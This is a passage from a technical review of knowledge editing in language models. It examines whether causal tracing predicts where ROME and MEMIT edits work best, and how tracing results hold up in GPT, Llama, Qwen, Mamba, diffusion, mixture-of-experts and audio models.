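ROME's formula protects the old keys through C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from the unedited model. C contains no record of earlier edits, so a later edit can undo them. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a second edit makes the key (0, 1) return (0, 1) again. The formula gives the matrix [[0.8, 0], [0.2, 1]], which returns (0.8, 1.2) for the key (1, 1). The first edit had changed the output for that key from (1, 1) to (0, 2), so the second edit removed 80% of the change.

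Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, observed this kind of damage when they applied ROME to up to 1,000 facts in sequence. At first, almost every new edit succeeded, but the model slowly forgot earlier edits, changed its answers about neighbouring subjects and got worse at general language tasks. Then, between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit caused the model to lose nearly all the earlier edits and its ability to do the language tasks, and new edits began to fail.

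The sudden collapse came mostly from a fault in the software. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the published code used the averaged key in some parts of the formula and the key from a single prompt in others. The denominator is always positive when both of its keys are the same, but it can come close to zero when they differ, and dividing by it then produces an enormous change. In the two-dimensional example, replacing one of the two keys with (1, −0.2) would shrink the denominator from 1.25 to 0.05.

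Using the averaged key throughout raised ROME's overall score after 5,000 successive edits in GPT-J to 80.2, from 57.5 with the original code. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) reached the same diagnosis independently. It measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Using consistent keys for the edits that had caused a collapse reduced the highest perplexity from more than 10,000 to at most 71 in each of three models.

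The correction doesn't stop the gradual damage. After those 5,000 edits, the corrected version passed 59.5% of the tests on neighbours, compared with 80.6% when each edit started from a fresh model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that two newer methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, both failed by about 2,000 successive edits in Llama 3 8B, while inserting 10,000 facts at once still worked.

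They trace the difference to how far the weights can drift. If every edit ignores the earlier ones, the upper limit on the size of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits. If the formula also protects the keys of earlier edits, as AlphaEdit's does, the limit grows only logarithmically. These are worst-case limits, so they don't predict when a particular model will fail. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that accumulating edits progressively distorted the directions in which the weight matrix has its largest effects, and that the model's general abilities declined at the same time.

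## Do traced layers predict where an edit works best?

Meng and colleagues averaged their traces over many facts and used the result to choose one layer for ROME. If a trace shows where a model stores a fact, it should help to choose the best layer for editing that fact. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Hase recalls why he and his colleagues began to doubt this. They had reproduced the average result, but about 20% of the facts seemed to be stored in later layers. Even for those facts, editing earlier layers worked better than editing the later ones.

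Hase and colleagues then compared tracing and editing fact by fact.

### One tracing effect for each fact and layer

The experiments used GPT-J and 652 facts from about a tenth of CounterFact. For each of these facts, the correct object appeared within the first 36 tokens of the model's continuation. Other facts were excluded because tracing can only locate a fact that is stored in the model.

For each fact, they traced the MLP outputs, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. At each layer, they kept the largest indirect effect, whichever token it came from, and divided it by the total effect of the noise:

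tracing effect = (P\*(o, with MLP outputs restored) − P\*(o)) / (P(o) − P\*(o))

The result is 0 if the restoration did nothing and 1 if it fully recovered the clean probability.

They then edited every fact with ROME at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, one layer at a time. They count layers from 1, so in GPT-J MEMIT edits layers 4 to 9 (3 to 8 when counting from 0), and ROME edits layer 6 by default.

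Many of the 652 traces peaked outside layers 4 to 9, including at layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20. Where exactly a peak falls in the early layers depends partly on how many layers are restored at once. With a window of ten, the result for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, but the result for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, because the model has no layers below layer 1. Large windows therefore favour layer 5 over the layers below it. This effect can't explain the peaks at layers 16 to 20, which are far from both ends of the model.

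### Scoring the edits

Let P be the probability of the new object before the edit and P′ its probability afterwards. The three scores are:

- Rewrite score: (P′ − P) / (1 − P), on the prompt used for the edit.
- Paraphrase score: the same formula on reworded prompts, averaged over the paraphrases available.
- Neighbourhood score: 1 − |P′ − P| / (0.5 + |P − 0.5|), on a prompt about a similar subject.

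The denominator in the neighbourhood score is the largest possible change in the probability. Suppose an edit raises the new object's probability for a neighbour from 0.1 to 0.28. The largest possible change is 0.9, so the score is 1 − 0.18/0.9 = 0.8.

In one record, the edit changes the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden. The paraphrase puts unrelated text before the university's name, and the neighbour is Ripollès, which is also in Spain. Hase and colleagues rely mainly on the rewrite score, because it measures what ROME optimises for.

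### What the trace adds to the choice of layer

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits there tended to be slightly less successful for facts with stronger traces at that layer. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

The second analysis used R², which measures how much of the variation in a score a set of predictions accounts for. It compares their squared errors with the errors from predicting the overall average every time:

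R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors of the overall average)

An R² of 0 means that the predictions are no better than the average, and 1 means that they are exact. Hase and colleagues predicted the rewrite score in three ways:

| Information used for the prediction | R² |
|---|---|
| Which layer ROME edited | 94.7% |
| The tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
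| Both | 94.8% |

Even when the trace's effect was allowed to vary by layer (last row), the trace added only 0.1 percentage points to a prediction based on the layer alone.

### How averages can agree when facts do not

Meng and colleagues found that, on average across facts, tracing effects and edit success were both high in the middle layers. The invented numbers below show how this can happen even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help predict where to edit it.

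| | Trace, layer 6 | Edit, layer 6 | Trace, layer 20 | Edit, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fact B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fact C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

On average, the trace is stronger and edits work better at layer 6 than at layer 20. For fact C, however, the trace is stronger at layer 20, where the edit scores 0.5, compared with 0.9 at layer 6. Within each layer, edits work equally well however strong the trace is.

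The layer alone predicts all six edit scores exactly, so its R² is 1 and the trace can't improve on it. The trace alone has an R² of about 0.09, only because the average trace effect and the average edit score are both higher at layer 6. Even these averages need not match closely. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the best range for editing overlapped with the traced site but did not coincide with it.

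### Five editing problems and four methods

Inserting a false fact might have little to do with where the model keeps the true one. Hase and colleagues therefore added four editing problems that resemble tracing more closely. For the university in Madrid, the five problems are:

| Problem | Input | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the usual problem) | Normal prompt | Make "Sweden" more probable |
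| Tracing reversal | Normal prompt | Make the model's answer to the noised prompt more probable |
| Fact erasure | Normal prompt | Make "Spain" less probable |
| Fact amplification | Normal prompt | Make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact forcing | Prompt with noise added to the subject | Make "Spain" more probable |

Fact forcing has little practical use, but it has the same input and goal as a trace. The fact erasure experiment used only the 489 facts to which GPT-J gave a probability of at least 2%, so that there was something to erase.

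They tried four methods on each problem: ROME, MEMIT spread over five layers, constrained fine-tuning of one layer, and constrained fine-tuning of five layers. The traces also restored five layers at a time, so the five-layer edits could cover exactly the layers a trace had restored.

In the next table, the first number in each cell is the R² from predicting the rewrite score using only the choice of layer, and the second is how much adding the tracing effect as a predictor raises that R². Both are in percentage points.

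| Problem | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | 75.6 + 0.2 | 77.5 + 0.2 | 94.7 + 0.1 | 67.7 + 0.1 |
| Tracing reversal | 6.7 + 0.0 | 75.1 + 0.1 | 29.4 + 1.5 | 21.2 + 0.6 |
| Fact erasure | 64.3 + 0.3 | 69.8 + 0.2 | 85.7 + 0.0 | 92.5 + 0.0 |
| Fact amplification | 38.3 + 1.0 | 42.4 + 1.1 | 88.0 + 0.0 | 90.5 + 0.1 |
| Fact forcing | 69.7 + 2.7 | 63.4 + 3.2 | 42.2 + 0.3 | 34.5 + 0.9 |

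The entry for tracing reversal with one-layer fine-tuning is uncertain. The appendix to Hase and colleagues' paper gives 6.7%, but a chart in the main text gives 29.4%, the same as for ROME. The trace adds almost no predictive power in either version.

The trace never added more than 3.2 points. The results for erasure and amplification are perhaps the most surprising, since knowing where a model stores a fact ought to help someone weaken or strengthen it. Editing five layers instead of one didn't noticeably strengthen the relationship between tracing results and edit success either.

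The link was clearest for fact forcing with fine-tuning, where edits at many layers were more successful for facts with stronger traces. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the noise in the input, because the other differences between the editing problems seemed not to matter. Results were similar for error injection, tracing reversal and amplification, which have different targets, and they were similar whether the edit raised or lowered a probability.

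Their explanation fits fact forcing, in which the edited layers receive a damaged subject and have to supply the missing information. Restoring clean MLP outputs in a trace does much the same thing, so tracing results should have some relation to edit success. The weakness of that relation needs explaining. Even for fact forcing, Hase and colleagues found that always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the trace to choose a layer.

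### Checks on the result

Hase and colleagues varied most parts of the experiment:

- Window size. Restoring ten layers at a time, as Meng and colleagues had done, gave nearly identical results.
- Token. They replaced the largest effect across tokens with the effect at the last subject token, where ROME makes its edit. There was no positive correlation with the rewrite score at any layer.
- Units. They also used the original measures, which are plain differences in probability. The correlation at layer 6 was −0.006.
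- Model. They repeated error injection and fact forcing in GPT-2 XL. The trace added 0.1 points for error injection with ROME and at most about 2 points in any condition.
- Dataset. On zsRE, which asks questions instead of giving sentences to complete, the layer alone had an R² of 79.5% and the tracing effect alone 4.2%.
- Localisation method. Instead of restoring activations in a corrupted run, they set MLP outputs at the subject's tokens to zero in a clean run and measured how much of the answer's probability disappeared. The correlations with edit success were again near zero.
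- Concentrated facts. They repeated the analysis on facts whose traces were strong in only a few layers.

Hase and colleagues' last check was whether tracing predicts edit success better for facts concentrated in a few layers. If GPT-J spreads most facts over many layers, any edited layer might contain part of the fact, and the choice of layer would hardly matter. They therefore selected the facts for which at most three layers, besides the peak itself, had an effect at least half as large as the peak, which left only 74 of the 652 facts. For these facts, the edit layer alone gave an R² of 92.7% for ROME's rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised it to 92.9%.

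The zeroing check tests whether a component is necessary rather than sufficient, so the negative result doesn't depend on which of the two is tested. However, all the experiments used short English prompts and models with at most 6 billion parameters.

### A ceiling on ROME's score

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. When almost every edit succeeds, even an accurate trace has few differences in success to predict.

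The appendix gives enough information to estimate how much this ceiling affected the main result. When Hase and colleagues predicted the rewrite score from the layer, the root mean square error was 0.073 and R² was 94.7%, which implies that the standard deviation of all the rewrite scores was about 0.32. If the average score was above 0.96 at every layer except the last, layer 28, it must have been close to zero at that layer for the scores to vary that much.

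Nearly all of the 94.7% therefore comes from the contrast between the last layer and the others. The averages for the other layers are all between 0.96 and 1, so differences among them can account for less than half a percentage point. Knowing only whether ROME edited the last layer would predict the scores almost as well as knowing the exact layer, so the figure isn't evidence that the choice among the other layers matters much.

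The low figure for the trace is also less impressive because the layer left only 5.3% of the variance unexplained. The trace could have added at most 5.3 percentage points, and it added 0.1, about 2% of that.

Some of the ceiling came from how Hase and colleagues set up the edits. They tuned each method at layer 6 for a high rewrite score (up to 99%) while trying not to lose too much performance on paraphrases and neighbours. Weaker edits might have shown differences between facts that these strong edits hid.

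Outcomes with more room to vary provide a better test. The table shows R² for several of them. The last column gives the increase in R² from adding the trace, as a fraction of the variance that the layer alone leaves unexplained.

| Method and score | Layer | Trace | Both | Share of the remainder explained by the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, rewrite | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% | 2% |
| ROME, paraphrase | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% | 3% |
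| ROME, neighbourhood | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% | under 1% |
| ROME, average of the three scores | 62.0% | 0.3% | 62.9% | 2% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer, rewrite | 75.6% | 6.2% | 75.8% | 1% |
| Fine-tuning of five layers, rewrite | 77.5% | 5.5% | 77.7% | 1% |
| Fact forcing, fine-tuning of five layers, rewrite | 63.4% | 10.0% | 66.6% | 9% |

All rows except the last are for error injection. The paraphrase score gives the fairest test of ROME because the layer left 72% of the variance unexplained, so an informative trace could have explained much more. The trace explained only about 3% of that remainder. For fine-tuning, the layer left about a quarter of the variance in the rewrite score unexplained, and the trace explained around 1% of that. The neighbourhood score is a weaker test because its averages were also close to their ceiling, all above 0.9.

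Even the small increases in R² aren't necessarily evidence for editing where the trace is strong, because R² also rises when the relation is negative. Stronger traces went with a somewhat lower average of ROME's three scores at most layers.

The ceiling therefore explains much of the contrast between 94.7% and 0.1%. It doesn't explain the missing link between tracing and editing, because there was also almost no link in the outcomes that were far enough from the ceiling to show one.

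### How much could the right layer gain?

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, measured how much choosing a separate layer for each fact could improve editing. They edited every fact at every layer with the corrected version of ROME, then compared the results at each fact's own best layer with those at the single layer that worked best for the whole dataset. The table gives the rewrite accuracy for two of their five datasets.

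| Model | CounterFact, best layer per fact | CounterFact, one fixed layer | WikiBio, best layer per fact | WikiBio, one fixed layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 98.7% | 89.0% | 82.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 99.95% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 100% | 93.0% | 85.4% |

On CounterFact, even a perfect method for choosing layers could raise rewrite accuracy by at most 1.3 points, which is independent evidence of the ceiling. On WikiBio, where the queries are longer, the possible gain was 6 to 8 points in two of the three models. These gains are probably somewhat overestimated, because the best of many results is partly due to chance. Still, WikiBio would be a better dataset than CounterFact for testing whether traces of individual facts can guide edits.

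The regressions by Hase and colleagues also leave a gap. Once they take the layer into account, they compare different facts at the same layer. An editor with one fact to change needs to compare different layers for the same fact. The two comparisons can disagree, as in these invented numbers:

| | Trace, layer 9 | Edit, layer 9 | Trace, layer 13 | Edit, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
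| Fact B | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.80 |

For each fact, the edit works better at the layer with the stronger trace, so following the traces would lead to the right layer both times. At each layer, however, fact B has the stronger trace but the worse edit, because it is harder to edit overall. Comparing the facts within each layer would therefore show a negative correlation between trace strength and edit success.

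This could hide a useful signal in the real data only if facts with strong traces were harder to edit in general. The published regressions don't rule that out. But for error injection with fine-tuning, the layer alone explains about three quarters of the variance, so differences between facts could account for at most the remaining quarter. Hase said in the AXRP interview that earlier layers gave better edits even though some facts traced to later ones, which also suggests that no useful signal was hidden.

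The best layer also depends on what counts as a good edit. Hase and colleagues measured essence drift, the change in what kind of thing the subject is, by having the unedited model write five continuations of "[subject] is a". They checked how much the edit raised the model's perplexity on those texts. Edits in later layers generally preserved the subject's other properties better, mostly the opposite of the trend for the other scores. Including this measure reduced the differences between layers and moved the best overall results slightly towards the middle of the model.

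### Overriding what other layers add

Hase and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why ROME works at layers where causal tracing locates little of the fact. Information about the answer builds up gradually in the residual stream, so an edit at one layer could add a vector strong enough to override what five or ten other layers contribute, whether earlier or later. They summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

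In the interview, Hase gives the example of a fact that seems to be in layer 10, even though editing layer 5 or layer 15 often works just as well. He calls the explanation speculative. A reviewer had asked for experiments to test it, but Hase and his colleagues knew of no good language model that consisted only of a residual stream.

They objected to Meng and colleagues' conjecture because the order of the layers matters, but that is also a difficulty for this idea. In the AXRP interview, Hase recalls that accuracy in Zhao and colleagues' work on BERT started at 80 or 90%. Swapping two neighbouring layers lowered it by 2 or 3 points, and swapping the first and last layers lowered it by about 30. He considers even 2 or 3 points a substantial loss.

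The difficulty may be smaller than it seems, because swapping layers and editing with ROME test different things. A swapped layer keeps its old weights and receives inputs it wasn't trained on. ROME leaves the layers in order and searches for a new value that works at the chosen layer, so the vector it adds at layer 5 can be quite different from the one at layer 15. Even if the model is sensitive to the order of its layers, an edit with a suitable vector could still work at many of them.

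Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hase, suggested that if tracing finds a fact in one place and editing works in another, perhaps the fact has no single location. Hase agreed that the results had probably disproved the simple picture of localised information. He thinks researchers now need to work out which components are necessary and which are sufficient, and how information passes from one to the next.

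Filan also suggested that a fact might correspond to a direction in the residual stream instead of a layer. In that case, successful edits at different layers should change the residual stream in similar ways. Hase didn't think anyone had tested exactly that. Such an experiment would also help test the override hypothesis, which requires each edit to outweigh the old information but doesn't require all edits to add the same vector.

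### Two different questions

Hase and colleagues think a trace can correctly identify which activations carry information about a fact while the model processes a prompt, even if it doesn't help identify where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. They therefore don't conclude that the traces are wrong.

The tracing results were more useful for choosing which token to edit. They pointed to the last subject token, and ROME works better there, on average, than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues note that this evidence is also an average across facts. A regression on individual facts would be a stronger test of whether traces predict the best token, and could rule out other explanations, such as the choice of layer.

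Tracing helped less in choosing between MLPs and attention than the original argument suggests. Hase and colleagues note that both kinds of module can have large tracing effects, and that it took further editing experiments to show that MLP weights were better to edit.

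## Do the results hold in other architectures?

Most of the evidence comes from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are small and old by today's standards. Researchers have since traced facts in other families of transformers, in a model without attention, and in models that fill in text in any order, split each MLP into many parts, or take speech or images as input. Only some of these studies also edited the model, which is necessary to test whether tracing shows where to edit.

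### Llama, Qwen and Gemma

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* covers 17 models: GPT models, Llama models, Qwen models, and Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its larger model R1. For each model, the researchers took 100 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly and made three interventions at the last subject token:

- Restoration. They traced attention and MLP outputs in the usual way, with noise on the subject.
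- Severing. They repeated the experiment with frozen MLPs, and did the same with attention.
- Knockout. They set the outputs of attention or the MLPs to zero in five neighbouring layers. They then measured the attributes rate, as Geva and colleagues had, but counted tokens close in meaning as well as exact matches.

Restoring early MLPs had large effects in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, as did restoring early attention in the Qwen-based models. The knockout results were consistent with this, since zeroing early attention in the Qwen-based models substantially lowered the attributes rate. The severing results were different, and the table shows how much of the indirect effect disappeared when the researchers severed each module in the layers where its effects were most concentrated.

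| Model | Attention severed | MLPs severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

The researchers argue that severing doesn't fully suppress attention, because information can take other routes. The attention column also shares a weakness with the frozen-attention test on GPT-J, because the other tokens of the name are still noisy. The MLP column doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that Qwen depends on its MLPs almost as much as Llama does. Early attention in Qwen therefore seems to work with the MLPs rather than replace them.

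Qwen's early attention might only be combining the parts of the subject's name. To check, the researchers repeated the traces with 100 single-token subjects, which have no parts to combine, and early attention still stood out. But it could be passing on the token's identity instead of looking up a fact.

The division between families has exceptions. Early attention also had a large effect in GPT-2 Large, and knockout pointed to early attention in Llama 3.2 3B. The DeepSeek models mostly resembled the models they were built from. The researchers couldn't explain the difference by the size of the MLPs, the number or type of attention heads, or the vocabulary. For example, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B have MLPs of similar width and the same type of attention, but their traces differ.

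They recommend targeting attention more than MLPs when editing Qwen models, but they didn't test this with any edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* used MEMIT to edit MLP layers 7 to 10 of Qwen2.5 7B, and all 500 CounterFact edits succeeded. The trace of that model showed a main site in the early MLPs and a secondary one in early attention. Editing MLPs can therefore work in Qwen, although editing attention could still be better. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) found that attention's effect in Qwen2.5 7B peaked in the first five layers. It proposes editing both attention and MLPs, using a separate trace to choose the layers for each.

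In Llama 3 models, tracing and editing give their strongest results in similar layers, although the results come from separate studies. *Moir* (2026), a paper on an editing method, reports that the trace of Llama 3.1 8B peaks at layer 4 and is strong in layers 2 to 8. The masked diffusion study tried MEMIT on every window of four neighbouring layers in Llama 3 8B and found that it worked best in layers 1 to 4.

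The location can also vary within one architecture. In *Moir*, the six neighbouring layers with the strongest trace were 6 to 11 in the base version of Qwen3 8B and 12 to 17 in the version trained to follow instructions. Someone who edited the instruction-trained version at the base version's layers would miss the traced range entirely, although some of the difference may be chance because each trace used fewer than 50 facts.

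For Gemma 2 2B, *Circuit-Diff* (2026) follows the MEMIT procedure and edits layers 3 to 10, where the effects of severing the MLPs and severing attention differed most. The researchers also ran MEMIT on eight candidate ranges, using the same 1,000 CounterFact records for each. Such a comparison is a better basis for choosing layers than a trace alone.

### Mamba, a model without attention

Mamba reads text one token at a time and carries information forward in a running state. Instead of attention and MLPs, each layer contains a single kind of block, whose output is

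o = W_o · (s ⊗ g)

where ⊗ multiplies two vectors number by number. The vector s brings in information from earlier tokens and depends on a matrix W_a. The vector g is a gate, computed from the current token's state with a matrix W_g. For example, if s is (2, 3) and g is (1, 0), the gate lets the first number through and blocks the second, and W_o receives (2, 0).

Sen Sharma and colleagues traced 400 facts in Mamba-2.8b, which has 64 layers, and in Pythia 2.8B, a transformer of the same size. They swapped subjects, for example Michael Jordan for Pelé, instead of adding noise. Mamba showed the same early and late sites as GPT models.

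It was less clear which part of Mamba corresponds to the MLPs. In Pythia, MLP outputs mattered only at the early site, and no component of Mamba followed this pattern strongly. Restoring s helped only at the late site, much like attention in a transformer. Restoring g helped more at the early site, but only weakly, and restoring o helped at both.

Sen Sharma and colleagues then severed each path in turn. At the last subject token, before about layer 27, severing o did the most damage, followed by g and then s. They also subtracted the separate effects of s and g from the effect of o. Much of the effect at the early site remained, and they attributed this remainder to W_o. Neither test isolates W_o. It doesn't change between runs, so restoring o is the same as restoring s and g together. The remainder therefore measures the interaction between s and g, like that between the drug and the aspirin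 in Pearl's example.

Editing gave a clearer answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues applied ROME to each of the three matrices at every layer, using 2,000 CounterFact records:

| Matrix | Where ROME worked | Weak points |
|---|---|---|
| W_a (information from earlier tokens) | A range of early to middle layers | Poor results on paraphrases in early layers |
| W_g (gate) | Early and middle layers | Sudden drops at some middle layers, and worse after about layer 43 |
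| W_o (output) | Early and middle layers, with the best overall scores | Worse after about layer 43 |

Tracing and editing put the end of the usable range at roughly the same layer. States at the last subject token had strong effects up to layer 46 and almost none afterwards. In another experiment, the researchers blocked information about the subject from reaching later tokens, and the probability of the right answer fell sharply around layers 43 to 48. This suggests that an edit above these layers comes too late, because later tokens have already received the information about the subject. The match therefore reflects when information leaves the subject, and doesn't show which layer stored it.

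The traces were less helpful for choosing which matrix to edit. Editing W_o worked better and more reliably than editing W_g. The traces could have suggested W_g, because the gate's effects were concentrated at the last subject token, as those of MLPs are in transformers.

### Masked diffusion models

Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that any model that reads from left to right will recall facts at the end of the subject, because the whole name is first available there. Masked diffusion models can be used to test this idea. They start with a fully masked answer and fill it in over several steps, and every token can attend to the text on both sides. The state at "The" in "The Space Needle" could therefore contain information about the whole name.

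*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares two masked diffusion models with ordinary left-to-right models. It pairs LLaDA 8B with Llama 3 8B, and Dream 7B with Qwen2.5 7B. In all four, the early site was at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs. Dream may have inherited this site from Qwen2.5, since its training started from Qwen2.5's weights. But LLaDA was trained from scratch, so a model can develop such a site without reading from left to right.

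The early peak remained weaker in the diffusion models even for facts that both kinds of model predicted equally well. Among facts whose correct answer had a probability between 0.4 and 0.5 on the uncorrupted prompt, the best restoration recovered 78% of the lost probability in Llama but 14% in LLaDA, and 77% in Qwen but 35% in Dream. The researchers conclude that recall in diffusion models is spread over more layers and positions.

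To compare traces with edits, they also moved a window of four layers through each diffusion model, edited the MLPs in each window with MEMIT, and measured how often the edits succeeded. They then ranked the windows by edit success and by tracing effect, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). They did the same for two other ways of locating facts. One multiplies each MLP output by its gradient, and the other sets MLP outputs to zero.

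| Correlation across layers | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing and gradients | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Tracing and zeroing | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Tracing and edit success | 0.98 | 0.33 |

In Dream, the three methods of locating facts agree almost perfectly with one another, but their results correlate only weakly with where edits succeed. Because the methods agree, a faulty tracing method is unlikely to explain the mismatch. The trace weakens after the early and middle layers, while edits succeed across a much broader range. Part of the low correlation may come from comparing rankings, since small chance differences decide the order when edits to many windows work almost equally well.

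The 0.98 figure for LLaDA compares layers after averaging over facts, so it doesn't contradict the near-zero result that Hase and colleagues found for individual facts. The traces and edits even used different sets of facts. The figure is the same kind of evidence as the match between average curves that Meng and colleagues reported for GPT-2 XL. Neighbouring windows also share three of their four layers, so the figure rests on fewer independent comparisons than there are windows.

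*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* examines the early site in LLaDA in more detail. Restoring the output of attention in layer 0 had an effect of 0.238, while no single MLP had an effect much above 0.03. Restoring the MLPs of layers 1 to 8 together had an effect of 0.781, and adding layer-0 attention raised this to 0.943. The researchers edited this early block, which includes layers 4 to 7, the best window for MEMIT in the other study. They also found a second peak in layers 18 to 25, which they interpret as passing the information on rather than retrieving it again.

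Smaller experiments with three more diffusion models mostly gave similar results. The exception was DiffuGPT-m, a 355-million-parameter model based on GPT-2 Medium. Its trace was strongest at the first subject token, but edits succeeded 91% of the time at the last subject token and only 62% at the first. Traces had seemed more useful for choosing a token than for choosing a layer, but in this model they would have led to the wrong token.

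An edit can fail even at a good location. The next table shows MEMIT's edit success rate for new answers of one token and of four tokens.

| Model | One token | Four tokens | Four tokens, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 89% | not needed |
| LLaDA 8B | 92% | 27% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 95% | not needed |
| Dream 7B | 97% | 34% | 80% |

MEMIT searches for a value that makes the model produce the new answer from a fully masked slot. If the new answer is "Inter Miami", the model may fill in "Inter" first and then have to predict "Miami" from a partly filled slot, which the search never covered. The correction includes partly filled answers in the search. It also uses more search steps, but adding those steps without partly filled answers raised LLaDA's score only to 39%. The correction edits the same layers as before, so the low scores came more from a poor choice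 of value than from a poor choice of site.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has multiple MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Restoring a layer's output therefore doesn't show which expert was responsible. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) looked for single experts responsible for recall in two models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers, each of which uses 8 of its 128 experts per token, while Mixtral 8x7B has 32 layers, each of which uses 2 of its 8.

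For each model, they used 256 CounterFact prompts, half to choose a layer and an expert and half to test the choice. They added noise to the subject and measured the logit difference between the true object and CounterFact's false one. They first restored the combined output of all active experts in a layer. To test one expert, they calculated what it contributed to the layer's output in the clean and noised runs, then added the difference to the noised run.

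| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen layer | 44 | 19 |
| Gain from restoring the whole layer | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Chosen expert | 69 | 6 |
| Gain from restoring that expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Advantage over other active experts in the layer | 0.400 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, one expert accounts for 51.4% of the layer's effect. Using the expert's contribution from a different fact gave a slightly negative result (−0.032), so the expert supplies something specific to the fact. Its contribution made the true object more probable in about two thirds of cases, but never made it the model's top answer. The effect also varied by type of fact, with gains above 1 for countries and places of work but almost none for genres, although each group contained only five to seven facts.

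In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other active ones. The two active experts together reproduced the layer's effect and did better on average than other pairs. A strong trace for a layer can therefore come from one important expert or from a combination of several. Lu and colleagues caution that the two models differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

Lu and colleagues patched only the last token of the prompt, so their layer 44 result in Qwen3 belongs with the late site rather than the early one. They made no edits and state that their method doesn't identify where knowledge is stored, so layer 44 shouldn't be read as the place where Qwen3 keeps its facts. *MoEEdit* (2026) adapts locate-then-edit to mixture-of-experts models by changing the weights of experts while trying to keep the routing stable. Routing adds a difficulty because an edit in one layer changes the input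 to routers in later layers, which may then select different experts.

### Speech and images

A model that answers spoken questions has an audio encoder, which turns sound into vectors, followed by a language model. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a speech generator to read factual prompts aloud and traced them in Qwen2-Audio 7B. They added noise to the part of the recording that contained the subject and restored nine layers at a time.

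On CounterFact, the hidden states with the largest effects were in the encoder, around layers 25 to 31, and at the first word of the subject. The MLPs with the largest effects were in the middle of the language model. Chung and colleagues conclude that the encoder and the language model store facts jointly. The evidence that the encoder stores facts is weak, because the noise enters at the encoder's first layer and the language model receives the spoken name only through the encoder. Restoring the encoder's states would help recover the correct answer even if those states only identified the name and stored no facts about the subject.

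Editing one encoder layer gave an overall score of 71.4, editing one layer of the language model gave 64.1, and editing both gave 77.6. The unedited model scored 29.1. These results support editing the encoder, but this could work by changing how the model represents the spoken name, without replacing a stored fact.

Chung and colleagues also edited the three layers with the strongest traces and concluded that tracing is a useful guide to where to edit. The table lists the scores in order of trace strength, with the layer in brackets.

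| Site | Strongest trace | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, first subject word | 71.7 (29) | 73.3 (28) | 73.3 (27) |
| Encoder, last subject word | 71.1 (29) | 70.8 (28) | 68.5 (27) |
| Language model, first subject word | 51.8 (2) | 32.3 (1) | 51.5 (7) |
| Language model, last subject word | 56.5 (12) | 57.6 (10) | 63.9 (8) |

The comparison includes no layers with weak traces, so it can't show that layers with strong traces are better to edit. Among the layers tested, trace strength predicts edit quality poorly. At the last subject word in the language model, editing the layer with the strongest trace gave the worst result.

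*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes the missing kind of control. It compares editing the last three layers of Gemma 3, which also accepts images, with editing layers chosen by causal tracing. Editing the traced layers raised each of the three standard scores by less than half a point. On two finer-grained tests, it raised generalisation from 70.9 to 75.0 but lowered the score for leaving other facts alone from 19.8 to 17.4. Choosing layers separately for each input raised generalisation on the finer test to 76.3 but lowered the standard generalisation score by about two points. The editor was a trained network that predicts weight changes, so the small differences may not carry over to ROME or MEMIT.

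## Does a successful edit show that the fact was stored there?

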